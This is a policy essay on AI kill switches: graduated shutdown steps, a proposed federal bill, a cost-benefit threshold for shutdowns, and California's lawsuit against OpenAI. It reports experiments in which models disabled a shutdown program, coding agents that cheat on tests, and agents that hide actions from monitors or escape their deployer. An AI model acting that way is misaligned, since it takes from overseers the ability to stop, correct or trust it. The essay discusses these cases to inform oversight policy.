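Different companies control the many parts of an AI service that someone could switch off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes interventions as narrow as blocking one internet address or disconnecting one chip, and as broad as disconnecting a data centre. Someone misusing a commercial model could lose access while everyone else kept it. Stopping an agent that has escaped without the deployer's knowledge might require several companies to act together.

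Before giving an order, an official would have to identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive step that would stop it, and who can take that step. If the practice's agent started sending abusive messages, its model supplier could stop them by cancelling one access key. Shutting down the model would also stop the messages, but it would interrupt every other customer's work.

Broad shutdowns can themselves do serious harm. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that most experts it describes consider kill switches impractical, partly because AI systems run across many data centres with backup systems. Power grids and financial systems are also interconnected, so a sudden stop in one place can affect others. The federal bill tries to reduce this risk. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could first make a company limit access,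 cut computing power or disable one capability, and the company might have to move customers to an earlier version of the model.

Self-hosted systems are the hardest to stop. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that a remote switch works only if the machine is connected and the user hasn't disabled the switch. A supplier can cut off an OpenClaw user who relies on a hosted model. If the model also runs on the user's computer, the authorities would have to find the computer or get its internet provider to cut the connection. The federal bill also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

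An agent may also interfere with its shutdown switch. In experiments that Világgazdaság describes, some models altered or disabled a shutdown program to finish their tasks. Tests of the switch therefore have to include an agent that is trying to keep working.

The British government rejected calls for a national switch in September, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The headline quotes the objection that Britain would still be at the mercy of American systems. That is a fair objection to relying on a British switch to prevent a worldwide disaster, but a British hospital would still benefit from being able to stop its own agent, wherever the developer is based.

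### When shutting down is worthwhile

Let q be the chance that a disaster will happen unless someone acts, H the harm it would do, and c the cost of acting. If the action would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile on average when

q × H > c

Suppose a one-day shutdown of a widely used model would cost $500 million and prevent a possible disaster that would cost $100 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5%. If cancelling one customer's access would prevent the same disaster for $50,000, it is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 2 million. A graduated response therefore lets officials act on much weaker evidence, as long as the smaller step works.

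The federal bill would let officials act without a calculation like this. They could act if unintended behaviour by an AI system caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a threshold far below SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. They could also act on warning signs, such as a system sabotaging an order to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended.

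The last of these is very broad. Coding agents often cheat on tests to get higher scores, which arguably counts as pursuing an unintended goal. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the danger, which should rule out a full shutdown in such a case. It would be safer if the bill also specified the evidence needed for each step, and required much stronger evidence for switching off a whole model than for blocking one account.

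Thierer also worries that a legal requirement creates a "false baseline of safety", which companies meet and never exceed. That could happen if the law only required a switch to exist. Regulators could instead hold unannounced drills and publish how long each developer took to stop every agent, including any started by other agents, and how many other customers lost service. Companies could then compete on the results.

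Drills would also help determine whether a stop mechanism should be mandatory. The case for a requirement would be strong if some developers took hours to halt test agents or left them running. If developers could halt them in seconds without a legal duty, a law would add little except for companies that refused to act. There is already better evidence for requiring developers to have a working stop mechanism than for giving governments the power to use it, because slow responses have been common and no company is known to have refused to stop a dangerous agent.

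### Existing law in court

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under existing law in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a considerable number of people, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains.

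OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each of two named defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each affected person as a separate violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those orders would matter much more than the basic penalties.

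The nuisance claim matters more for people who never dealt with OpenAI. If it succeeds, developers will have a legal reason to protect outsiders from their tests even where no AI law applies. The court would also have to weigh the danger of those tests against the social value of testing dangerous abilities. If the claim fails because nuisance law doesn't fit, legislators will have a stronger reason to write specific rules for tests.

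An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The investigation doesn't show that a company broke the law, and it could end without any action.

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, much as Bonta is trying to do under California law. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, since a company that advertises human oversight and doesn't provide it may have deceived its customers. But it could also lead cautious legal departments to advise against specific promises. A statutory duty to publish a safety framework, like the one in SB 53, prevents large developers from avoiding liability by staying silent.
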